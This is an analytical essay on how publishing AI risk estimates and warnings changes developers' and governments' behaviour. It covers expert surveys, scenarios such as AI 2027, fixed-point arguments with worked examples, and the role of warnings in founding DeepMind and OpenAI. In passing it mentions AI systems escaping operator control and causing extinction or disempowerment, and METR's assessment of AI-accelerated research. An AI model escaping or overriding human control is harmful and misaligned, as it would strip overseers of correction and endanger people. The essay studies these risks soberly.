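# How published AI risk estimates change what developers and governments do

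## What a published risk estimate is, and how it can change its own subject

A forecast about people can change what they do, and so change the chance that it comes true. The standard example is a bank run that the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Merton invented the bank, though hundreds of real ones failed in much the same way in the 1930s. The Last National Bank is solvent and flourishing on a Wednesday morning in 1932, when a false rumour spreads that it cannot pay its debts. Depositors who believe the rumour queue to withdraw their savings, and the queue alarms other depositors. Because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the Last National collapses by Thursday night, which makes the rumour true.

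Merton concluded that public predictions "become an integral part of the situation", and that this happens only in human affairs. Halley's comet, one of his examples, keeps to its orbit whatever astronomers predict. In another example, which is closer to the arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), the representatives of two countries become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each side arms in response to the other's moves, and the stockpiles help to bring on the war. In a footnote, Merton also mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true, but he did not pursue it. Later writers rediscovered the idea under other names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in an Oxford handbook of sociology, lists several, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

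Researchers, companies and campaigners now publish predictions of this sort about AI, and the people whose actions affect the outcome can read them. Here, a *risk estimate* is a published probability, date range or graded judgment about harm from AI. A *warning* is a public statement that AI may cause grave harm, with or without a number. A *reflexive effect* is a change in what people do caused by publishing an estimate. An estimate is *self-fulfilling* if publishing it makes the stated outcome more likely, and *self-defeating* if publishing it makes the outcome less likely.

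These definitions depart from Merton's on one point. His self-fulfilling prophecy has to start out false, as the rumour did. A probability is harder to call false: if someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, neither a catastrophe nor its absence refutes the figure, and nobody has the true one to compare it with. So only the direction of the effect counts here. One estimate may also push in both directions at once, if it persuades one company to slow down and convinces a rival that there is no time to lose. (Whether any figure can still be correct after everyone has reacted to it is a separate question, and partly a mathematical one.)

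### The kinds of estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that surveys people who publish AI research, produces some of the most quoted risk estimates. It released its latest survey in September 2026, using answers researchers had given in December 2024. As Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. In one question, it asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least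 25%.

A median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the 2023 round. Kauk's 2026 reanalysis, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to this question ran from 0% to 70%. The wording of a question also affects the answers a great deal. In the 2024 round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing. The sample also probably underrepresents staff of the *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

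Some individuals publish their own estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works at the frontier developer Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times reported the figure in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), but the summary at the top of the article changed "the next decade" to "this decade", shortening the period by several years. Personal estimates also differ in their time periods and assumptions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports two. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and named no period, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving spoke in a series of filmed interviews. According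 to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the makers of the series admit that they approached people through their own contacts and that mostly those with something to say agreed to appear.

None of these people calculated their estimates from past cases, because there are none. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted by the International Business Times in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Others give no number. Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, spoke that same month of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s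 human extinction warning*.

A timeline forecast gives a date for a capability instead of a probability of harm. It matters to risk because the date determines how long developers and governments have to solve the safety problems. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it. Naam disputes the data behind such dates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from internal OpenAI and Google figures that AI manages much shorter stretches of real research work than the benchmark trends imply, and that the gap is growing.

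Lifland and his co-authors belong to the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that also writes scenarios, which are dated stories of how events might go. The best known is *AI 2027*, released in April 2025. As Astral Codex Ten summarized it in *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents that write code speed up AI research during 2027, AI far beyond human ability follows by early 2028, and China steals the leading American model and stays close behind in an arms race. Lifland defended the format in an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He granted that every added detail makes the whole story less likely, but said that vague statements give people nothing specific to examine. Readers may, however, mistake the year in the title for the team's prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, has since written that the team's estimates were later than 2027 when the scenario came out.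 By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved on to a newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

Developers also assess their own models. Anthropic has set a threshold for when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and in its August 2026 risk report it said it did not believe its models had reached it. It then let METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, spend 11 weeks inside the company examining that claim. METR's best guess was that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible, according to 80,000 Hours in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on this investigation, thinks the company has already crossed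 it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

An open letter usually contains a warning and a list of names, but no estimate. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement carries weight because of who signed it, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the signatories are independent of the industry.

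Published estimates use the figure of ten per cent for different dangers, so a reader who remembers only the number may well react to the wrong one. Ten per cent is the surveyed researchers' median for extinction or disempowerment at any time in the future, and it is Hubinger's lower bound for extinction alone within ten years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about the next five years under business as usual, and 18 of 24 AI risks passed ten per cent for a catastrophe, which could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of May and June 2026, set a lower threshold and got higher figures. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) 70%, that an AI-driven event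 will kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050.

### Readers, conduct and risk

Saying that an estimate "had an impact" can mean that people read it, that it changed what they did, or that those changes altered the risk. Each claim needs its own evidence, and there is less evidence available for each than for the one before it.

It is easy to show that people read published risk estimates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods records that the first survey was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. When Hubinger gave his figure, Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted a rise in questions about "p(doom)", the slang for a person's probability of AI catastrophe. US Vice President JD Vance also seems to have known about *AI 2027*. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying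 a report in The Guardian, says that he appeared to refer to it in an interview about the AI arms race with China. That is a reason to think that the scenario reached the White House, but it is not evidence that the White House did anything differently.

To show that a published estimate changed what people do, we need to know what they did before and after, and rule out other explanations for the difference. The clearest recent case concerns other forecasters. After METR published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and his team named the METR report as the biggest single influence on its new forecasts. Even here there is another possible explanation, since the blogger thezvi complains in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the forecasters should have made much of this change months earlier, based on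 what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying. The case is also evidence only of a change in forecasts, and leaves open whether any developer trained a model more slowly or more quickly because of the report.

Accepting a high estimate doesn't commit anyone to a particular course of action. About half the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. But when AI Impacts asked them which global pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one, and 29% the current one. Opinion may have shifted since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though the two surveys' questions are too different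 to measure a trend.

The hardest claim to establish is that publication changed the risk, because this requires knowing what would have happened without the estimate. Merton's bank was hypothetical, so he could stipulate that it would otherwise have survived for years. For a real case, he compared industries. White trade unionists of his day kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Shut out of the unions and many other jobs, some Black workers had little choice but to work for employers facing a strike. Merton observed that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared in the industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. AI has no comparison industry without published estimates, because a handful of frontier developers are in a single race and can all read the same ones.

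The outcome will not show whether the estimate was right either. Merton warned that someone who makes a self-fulfilling prophecy "will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. If a self-defeating warning works, the disaster does not happen, and the person who gave it looks like an alarmist.

### Choices inside a risk model

Forecasters often draw a risk model as boxes joined by arrows, where an arrow means that what happens in one box affects the probabilities in the next. Four boxes are enough to show where publishing an estimate has an effect. The first is a developer's choice whether to train and release a more capable model now or hold back until safety work catches up. The second is a government's choice whether to require safeguards. Arrows run from both to a third box, an AI failure, such as a system that escapes its operators' control. Another arrow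 runs from the failure to the fourth box, harm.

A *chance node* is a point in such a model where an event or an actor's choice gets a probability. A *decision node* is a point where someone makes a choice and the model assigns it no probability. Failure and harm are chance nodes for everybody, but the first two boxes can be either type, depending on who is using the model. Whether the developer will hold back is a chance node for an outside forecaster, who has to guess, but a decision node for the developer's board, which makes the choice and would gain nothing from an estimate of its own decision.

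Suppose the chance of failure is 20% if the developer presses on and the government stays out, but 4% if either acts cautiously. Suppose also that half of all failures lead to harm. The chance of harm is then 10% in the reckless case and 2% in the cautious one. Both are *conditional estimates*, probabilities of harm given a stated policy or action. If the choices are decision nodes, the model gives only these. A forecaster who treats the choices as chance nodes and gives the reckless case a 75% probability can also calculate an overall chance of harm: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 2% = 8%.

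Now the forecaster publishes the 8%. Publication adds an arrow that was not in the drawing, from the finished model back to the first two boxes, because the developer and the government can read it. If the figure frightens them and the chance of the reckless case drops to 50%, the probability of harm falls to 6%. If the developer instead reads it as a sign that rivals are about to press ahead, and the chance of the reckless case goes up to 90%, the probability of harm rises to 9.2%. The 8% was a *no-response estimate*, the probability of harm if nobody changes course because of the estimate, and it describes the world correctly only for as long as nobody acts on it. (Such texts may also influence AI models trained on them, as Kauk suspects after finding that 241 language models put the existential risk at about 10%, but the subject here is people and institutions.)

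Publishing the conditional estimates doesn't make them wrong, as long as publication directly affects only the two choices. The 10% and the 2% describe what follows from each course of action, and neither depends on how likely anyone is to take it. Several of the real estimates have this form, at least in part. Williams's 70% is conditional on no regulation or coordinated slowdown, the 272 experts answered for business as usual, and Lifland and his colleagues included their proviso about a deliberate slowdown. The AI Impacts question has no such condition, so each researcher who answered it had to guess how companies and governments would behave in the coming decades, including how they would respond to surveys of AI researchers.

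## When an estimate can stay true after people react to it

The forecaster who published 8% was wrong however the developer reacted, but some forecasts about people can stay true after they are published. Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped to found game theory, concluded in 1928 that none could. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023), he argued that a forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described and would therefore be invalid.

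Two papers from 1954 showed that if an outcome responds to a published forecast without sudden jumps, there is at least one figure a forecaster can publish that will still be correct after everyone has read it and reacted. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied forecasts of a market price. Herbert Simon's paper studied election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leader (a bandwagon effect) or towards the candidate who is behind (an underdog effect).

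The *response function* R(p) gives the true probability of harm once someone has published the figure p. In the earlier example, R(8%) was 6% if the figure frightened the developer. A published figure is correct when R(p) = p, and such a figure is called a *fixed point*.

Simon's proof can be drawn as a graph in a square, with the published probability p along the bottom and the true probability that follows, R(p), up the side, both running from 0 to 100%. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve of R(p) starts on the left edge, at the risk that follows a published figure of 0%, which must be on or above the diagonal. It ends on the right edge, on or below the diagonal. If the curve has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and the published figure at that point is correct.

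In symbols, the argument is that R(p) − p is at least 0 when p is 0 and at most 0 when p is 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a small change in p never makes R jump, the difference must equal 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Grunberg and Modigliani also extended the proof to forecasts of several quantities at once. Their proof requires the predicted quantity to have upper and lower limits. A probability always has them, so for risk estimates the argument depends on continuity.

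### Three invented responses

Suppose first that the risk of an AI disaster is 30% if nobody reacts to the estimate, and that each percentage point in the published estimate leads to precautions that reduce the risk by half a point. If p is the published estimate, the resulting risk is R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p, until p reaches 60% and the risk is zero. If a forecaster publishes 30%, the precautions lower the risk to 15%. If the forecaster then corrects the estimate to 15%, people take fewer precautions and the risk rises to 22.5%. Each correction overshoots by half as much as the one before, and the estimates settle at the fixed point of 20%, where 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

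Now suppose that developers treat a high estimate as a sign that their rivals are close to very powerful AI, and cut corners to keep up. The risk is 5% without any reaction, and each percentage point in the published estimate adds 0.6 of a point, so R(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p. The fixed point is 12.5%. An estimate of 5% would be correct while it stayed private, but publishing it would raise the risk to 8%. An estimate of 12.5% would be too high if it stayed private, but publishing it would raise the risk to 12.5% and make it correct.

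In the last case, a government acts only if the published figure is 10% or more, and acting cuts the risk from 20% to 5%. If the forecaster publishes 20%, the government acts and the risk falls to 5%. If the forecaster publishes 5%, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 20%. No figure is correct, because any figure of 10% or more leads to a risk of 5%, and any lower figure leaves the risk at 20%. The least inaccurate figure is 10%, which is still five points too high.

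A published figure can be correct again if the government responds gradually. Suppose its chance of acting is p/0.2, so that it is 50% when the published figure is 10% and 100% when the figure is 20%. For figures up to 20%, R(p) = 0.20 − 0.75p, and the fixed point is about 11.4%. At that figure the government has a 57% chance of acting, and the weighted average of the 5% risk if it acts and the 20% risk if it doesn't is 11.4%. The same formula applies if the government has a sharp threshold but the forecaster considers every value between 0 and 20% equally likely. Then 11.4% is correct given what the forecaster knows, although an official who knew the threshold would put the risk at either 5% or 20%.

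The table shows what happens in each case if the forecaster keeps replacing the published figure with the risk that it produced.

| Figure published | Precaution | Racing | Sharp threshold | Gradual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 2nd | 15% | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| 3rd | 22.5% | 9.8% | 20% | 16.3% |
| 4th | 18.8% | 10.9% | 5% | 7.8% |
| 5th | 20.6% | 11.5% | 20% | 14.1% |
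| 6th | 19.7% | 11.9% | 5% | 9.4% |
| Correct figure | 20% | 12.5% | none | 11.4% |

Republishing leads to the correct figure only when the reaction is mild. If each extra point in the published estimate lowered the risk by more than one point, every correction would overshoot by more than the last, even though a correct figure existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar condition in performative prediction, the branch of machine learning that deals with predictions that affect their own data. They also point out that in the basic theory, the same prediction always gets the same response, whatever was predicted before. That assumption is probably too simple for AI, because a data centre that a company built in response to a high estimate will still be there after the estimate comes down.

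Researchers disagree about how often real responses jump. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, accepts the 1954 proof but argues that its assumptions fail in many of the cases social scientists care about. In a town with ten voters, for example, a candidate's share can be 20% or 30% but not 25%. Shoppers treat $39.99 and $40 as quite different prices. People also round what they read, so they react the same way to 42.9% and 43%.

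The point about vote shares doesn't apply to a risk estimate, because a probability can take any value. Rounding does apply, but it causes little error if the response is otherwise gradual. With the gradual threshold, publishing 11% instead of 11.4% leads to a true risk of 11.75%. Rules with a fixed cutoff, such as a law that requires action once an estimate reaches 10%, are a more serious problem. Even a gradual response may not be enough for an estimate to stay true. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

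Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who may choose figures partly at random can stay accurate on average, however abruptly people respond. With the sharp threshold, the forecaster could publish 9.9% a third of the time and 10% the rest of the time. The government would then act in two cases out of three, and disaster would follow in about 10% of all cases, close to the average published figure. But each forecast would still be wrong by at least five points, and Perdomo's method needs to learn from many observed outcomes, which nobody will have for an AI catastrophe.

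### Several correct figures

The response curve can cross the diagonal only once if risk always falls as the published figure rises, but it can cross several times if risk rises with the figure. Suppose developers ignore any figure up to 10%, and the risk stays at 5%. Between 10% and 25% they start to race, and each extra percentage point in the published figure adds two percentage points of risk. Above 25% they are already racing as hard as they can, and the risk stays at 35%. This curve is flat, then steep, then flat again, and it crosses the diagonal at 5%, 15% and 35%.

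In this world, a forecaster who published either 5% or 35% would be right. An estimate of 15% would also be right, but unstable. A forecaster who starts at 16% and keeps updating would move to 17%, 19%, 23%, 31% and then 35%, while one who starts at 14% would move to 13%, 11%, 7% and then 5%. A two-point difference in the first announcement, well within the error of any real estimate of AI risk, therefore leads to a thirty-point difference in the risk. Studying the AI systems alone could not show which figure to publish, because the published figure partly determines the risk.

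Merton's bank works this way because it is safe as long as depositors think it is. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) calls such depositors "trackers" because they do what they expect others to do. If everyone in a group is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, practically any forecast of the group's behaviour comes true. The paper's "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who choose the road they think will be empty. Among hermits, the numbers swing back and forth but settle on a single value as long as people correct only part of their error each time.

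A developer that speeds up because it expects its rivals to speed up is a tracker, so several correct figures are conceivable for AI. But this requires that, over some range, one more point in the published estimate adds more than one point to the true risk. A single survey of researchers is unlikely to have so large an effect when developers also watch each other's products, hiring and spending. Such an effect is easier to imagine from a claim that many powerful people believe at once, such as a claim that a rival is about to win.

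### What the forecaster would have to know

The theorem does not help a forecaster find the correct figure. Palacio-Vera points out that to calculate it, the forecaster must know readers' whole response, including how much they believe the forecast, and each degree of belief has a different correct figure. In the precaution example, suppose readers distrust the source and react as if the published number were half its size. The correct figure is then 24% instead of 20%. If the forecaster published 20% because they expected readers to believe it fully, the true risk would be 25%.

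Readers also differ in how they react. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues trace the bandwagon effect to quick, unreflective judgment and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness, so the same poll can push different voters in opposite directions. AI risk estimates could do the same to their readers. Suppose the risk without any reaction is 15%, and for each point in the published estimate, cautious readers lower the risk by half a point and racing readers raise it by 0.6. The two reactions nearly cancel, which leaves R(p) = 0.15 + 0.1p and a correct figure of about 16.7%. Someone who looked only at the total risk would conclude that publication hardly mattered, although both groups had changed their behavior a good deal. The reactions would no longer nearly cancel if the estimate reached only one group.

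Philosophers have argued about which reactions make a prediction reflexive. According to Harel, Roger Buck opened the main debate in 1963, relying on the 1954 theorem and holding that reflexive predictions pose no special problem. Buck called a prediction reflexive only if people believe it and act on it, and if changing whether it was published would have changed whether it was true. George Romanos objected in 1973 and proposed a broader definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way someone words and spreads it helps make it true or false. Harel finds this too broad. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports there will be about scientific articles. Editors run stories about the prediction because the subject is fashionable, without judging whether it is right, and their stories make it come true.

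Harel excludes that case because nobody reacted to a belief, but an estimate of R has to include it. An investor may put money into AI because everyone is discussing a frightening number, and this changes the risk even if the investor doesn't believe the number. Romanos's emphasis on wording and circulation also points to a weakness in the notation R(p), which looks as if it depends only on the figure. An estimate of 10% is likely to have a different effect in the appendix of a survey than on the front page of a newspaper. Strictly, each way of publishing has its own response function.

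Buck and Romanos were concerned with predictions that turn out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, loosened the definition so that publication only has to change the probability of the event. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. An analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Smith's chance drops from over 99.9% to under 0.1%. Even this forecast isn't self-fulfilling under the older definition, because the coins could have produced either result, however unlikely, with or without it. Kopec ends by noting that publishing a probability can have the same kind of effect, so announcing a 90% chance might move the true chance closer to 90% or further away.

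The direction of that movement is hard to predict from what people intend. Popper's "Oedipus effect" is named after a myth in which a father abandons his infant son to escape a prophecy, and so causes the events that fulfil it. Similarly, a developer's precaution may add to the danger, and a forecaster who assumed it would reduce the danger would get even the slope of R wrong.

Measuring how people respond to a prediction would be better than guessing, and Harel proposes a test that doesn't require knowing what would have happened without the prediction. The test is whether a theory's predictions were accurate before people believed it and began to fail afterwards. For example, an economist's wheat forecasts might be accurate until farmers learn of them and plant less. The test needs a series of outcomes, so it can't work for a catastrophe that has never happened, but it might work for forecasts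 of smaller things, such as release dates or spending on safety.

Experiments in a much simpler setting provide some evidence that predictions alter choices. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 people. In the main task, one box held a dollar and a second held either three dollars or nothing, and participants could take both boxes or only the second. Some were told that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held three dollars only if the AI had predicted they would leave the sure dollar behind. Taking both boxes always paid a dollar more, because the contents were already fixed. Yet the odds of giving up the sure dollar were 3.39 times as high as when a random device had filled the second box.

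In a version with five rounds, the accuracy of the supposed AI rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although its predictions never changed. The increase came mainly from the group for whom it always predicted "both boxes". The uncertain box was always empty for them, so they may have learned where the money was. Participants also chose without seeing the prediction, and there was no real predictor. The result therefore concerns the effect of believing that a prediction exists, and doesn't show how a company would respond to a risk estimate of 20% instead of 10%.

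Some reactions may be impossible to know in advance. Harel describes a physicist who correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer reads the prediction and invents a technology that can. Harel concludes that no correct public prediction is possible in such cases, because nobody could have described the response beforehand. That seems too strong for a forecast stated as a probability, since a forecaster can include some chance that somebody will invent a solution. But that chance would be largely a guess, and a warning about AI may itself prompt the invention.

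People may also set out to prove the forecaster wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani accepted that no public prediction could succeed in that case, and compared the situation to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show his coin first. They thought such cases unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, and suggests that farmers under price controls might grow too little wheat on purpose, to discredit the official whose forecasts justify the price. This is a smaller worry with estimates of catastrophe, because a developer could embarrass the forecaster only by making a disaster less likely. It matters more for predictions of a company's own conduct. Rummens and Cuypers conjecture that people have "take-it-or-leave-it control" over predictions of their behaviour that someone reveals to them. For example, a board that reads it has a 75% chance of pressing ahead can decide not to.

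### Correct figures with bad results

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how people would respond might prefer not to publish the correct figure. In the precaution example, publishing the correct 20% leaves a risk of 20%, while publishing an exaggerated 30% would leave only 15%. In the racing example, publishing the correct 12.5% leaves a risk of 12.5%, while publishing a false 5% would leave 8%. Someone who cared only about preventing harm would therefore have a reason to overstate the risk in the first case and understate it in the second, at least until readers noticed and began to discount the numbers.

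With the S-shaped response, however, the forecaster can publish either 5% or 35% and be accurate. The 5% estimate is the obvious choice because it leads to a lower risk. Perdomo makes the general point that a forecast can match the outcomes it produces and still be a poor one, because a different forecast would have led to better outcomes.

A bad fixed point can also be hard for forecasters to recognise once they have settled on it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable predictions to echo chambers, because the data people collect after publication never contradict them. If forecasters in the S-shaped example settled on 35%, they could not learn from their observations that an estimate of 5% would also have stayed true.

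## Did warnings about AI lead to the founding of competing laboratories?

In the racing examples above, alarming estimates hurried existing developers, but warnings may also have helped create new ones. Before they started their companies, several of today's AI founders were worried that AI could end humanity. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that one of the people who warned about this risk played a part in the decision to start the company.

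The strong form of the claim is that laboratories would not be racing one another today if nobody had published the warnings. The weak form is that a race would have come anyway, but the warnings changed who founded the laboratories, when, and with what aims. Evidence about a few people's motives could establish the weak form, but the strong form also depends on what everyone else would have done in their place.

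Most of the early warnings argued, without putting a number on the risk, that a machine far more intelligent than people would be very hard to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, was one of the first to take the idea seriously, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a widely read book about it, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in August 2015, put the annual budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. If these groups helped to start a race, they did it through their readers and acquaintances, since they had little money.

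### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Legg had already written his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, and thought such machines were both possible and dangerous. *What is superintelligence?* (2016), a reposted introduction to the subject, quotes him calling superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century". It also says that DeepMind made Google promise to set up an AI ethics board as a condition of the sale.

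It is harder to tell how much the people issuing warnings influenced Legg. His thesis supervisor, Marcus Hutter, was an academic who studied general intelligence mathematically, so Legg could also have come to the subject through ordinary research. A founder can also believe that a technology is dangerous while building it for other reasons, such as curiosity or money.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel at an annual AI conference that Yudkowsky hosted and Thiel paid for, and won his backing. A review of Keach Hagey's biography of Altman mentions that Thiel also mentored both Yudkowsky and Altman (Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*).

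If that account is right, Yudkowsky's warnings helped DeepMind more by bringing people together than by persuading anyone of the danger. Anyone who warns that superhuman AI could kill everybody first has to argue that it is possible, and an investor can accept that argument while disregarding the warning.

DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere. Vicarious, another AI company founded in 2010, raised funds from Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who later dismissed fears about AI as "hysterical". This shows that AI companies could attract investors who weren't worried. But Elon Musk, who feared AI, also backed Vicarious, and one of its founders had worked at Thiel's venture capital firm, so it is not a clear example of a company that grew up outside the same circle.

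### OpenAI

OpenAI's founding is much better documented. In early 2015 Altman was running Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, and had no AI laboratory. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the subject.

Altman's second post, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, called for regulation. He wanted governments to monitor progress, to require safeguards such as computers with no network connection once development passed a certain point, and to fund research by groups that complied. He hoped that regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", because a great deal would depend on the first machine intelligence. He did not suggest starting a laboratory. He thanked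 Dario Amodei, who would later co-found Anthropic, among others for reading drafts.

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails from a later lawsuit and from OpenAI's own releases, includes the exchange.

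A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, in which safety was to be "a first-class requirement". The two had also been discussing a public letter calling for regulation. Altman suggested delaying the letter until the laboratory was under way, because he expected more people to support it then, according to the court document in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. Musk agreed to everything.

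Musk had called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and given $10 million for research into the danger, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for general readers. In a later interview, quoted by a commenter on the email archive, he said OpenAI existed because Google's co-founder Larry Page had not been taking AI safety seriously enough. In a New York Times account quoted in the same discussion, Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life.

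Musk also worried about who would control AI. He complained in 2016 of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that he was worried Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) Altman gave a similar reason in public when OpenAI launched in December 2015, saying he wanted AI to be available to everyone instead of to one entity "a million times more powerful than any human", as quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*. A fear of monopoly is different from a fear of extinction, and someone could have it without reading Bostrom. But fearing that a monopoly on AI would amount to a dictatorship requires believing, as the warnings argued, that AI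 could become overwhelmingly powerful.

The emails also contain a private estimate that seems to have affected behaviour within days. On 19 February 2016 Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, and wanted OpenAI to work with "a high sense of urgency". Three days later, when Brockman asked how much to offer recruits, Musk told him to go higher, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind". Earlier, on the day OpenAI launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's new staff, and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 the next day.

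OpenAI's founders received at least one warning that their own project might increase the danger. Six days after the launch, the blog Slate Star Codex published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which compared OpenAI's plan to share AI widely with sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in the court documents emailed the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his co-founders. Sutskever replied within the hour that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system suddenly becomes far more capable, and that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building such AI. Musk replied "Yup". In this exchange, the two men applied the warning to what OpenAI would publish, and neither asked whether the laboratory should exist.

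Altman credited Yudkowsky much later, in an early 2023 Twitter post that called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, as quoted in The Spectator. Altman also wrote that nobody had "done more to accelerate AGI" and that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize. An unsigned blog post, *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), suggests that Altman may have been taunting Yudkowsky, who had said he cried at night after OpenAI was created. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, mentions the Nobel Prize remark without suggesting that Altman was joking.

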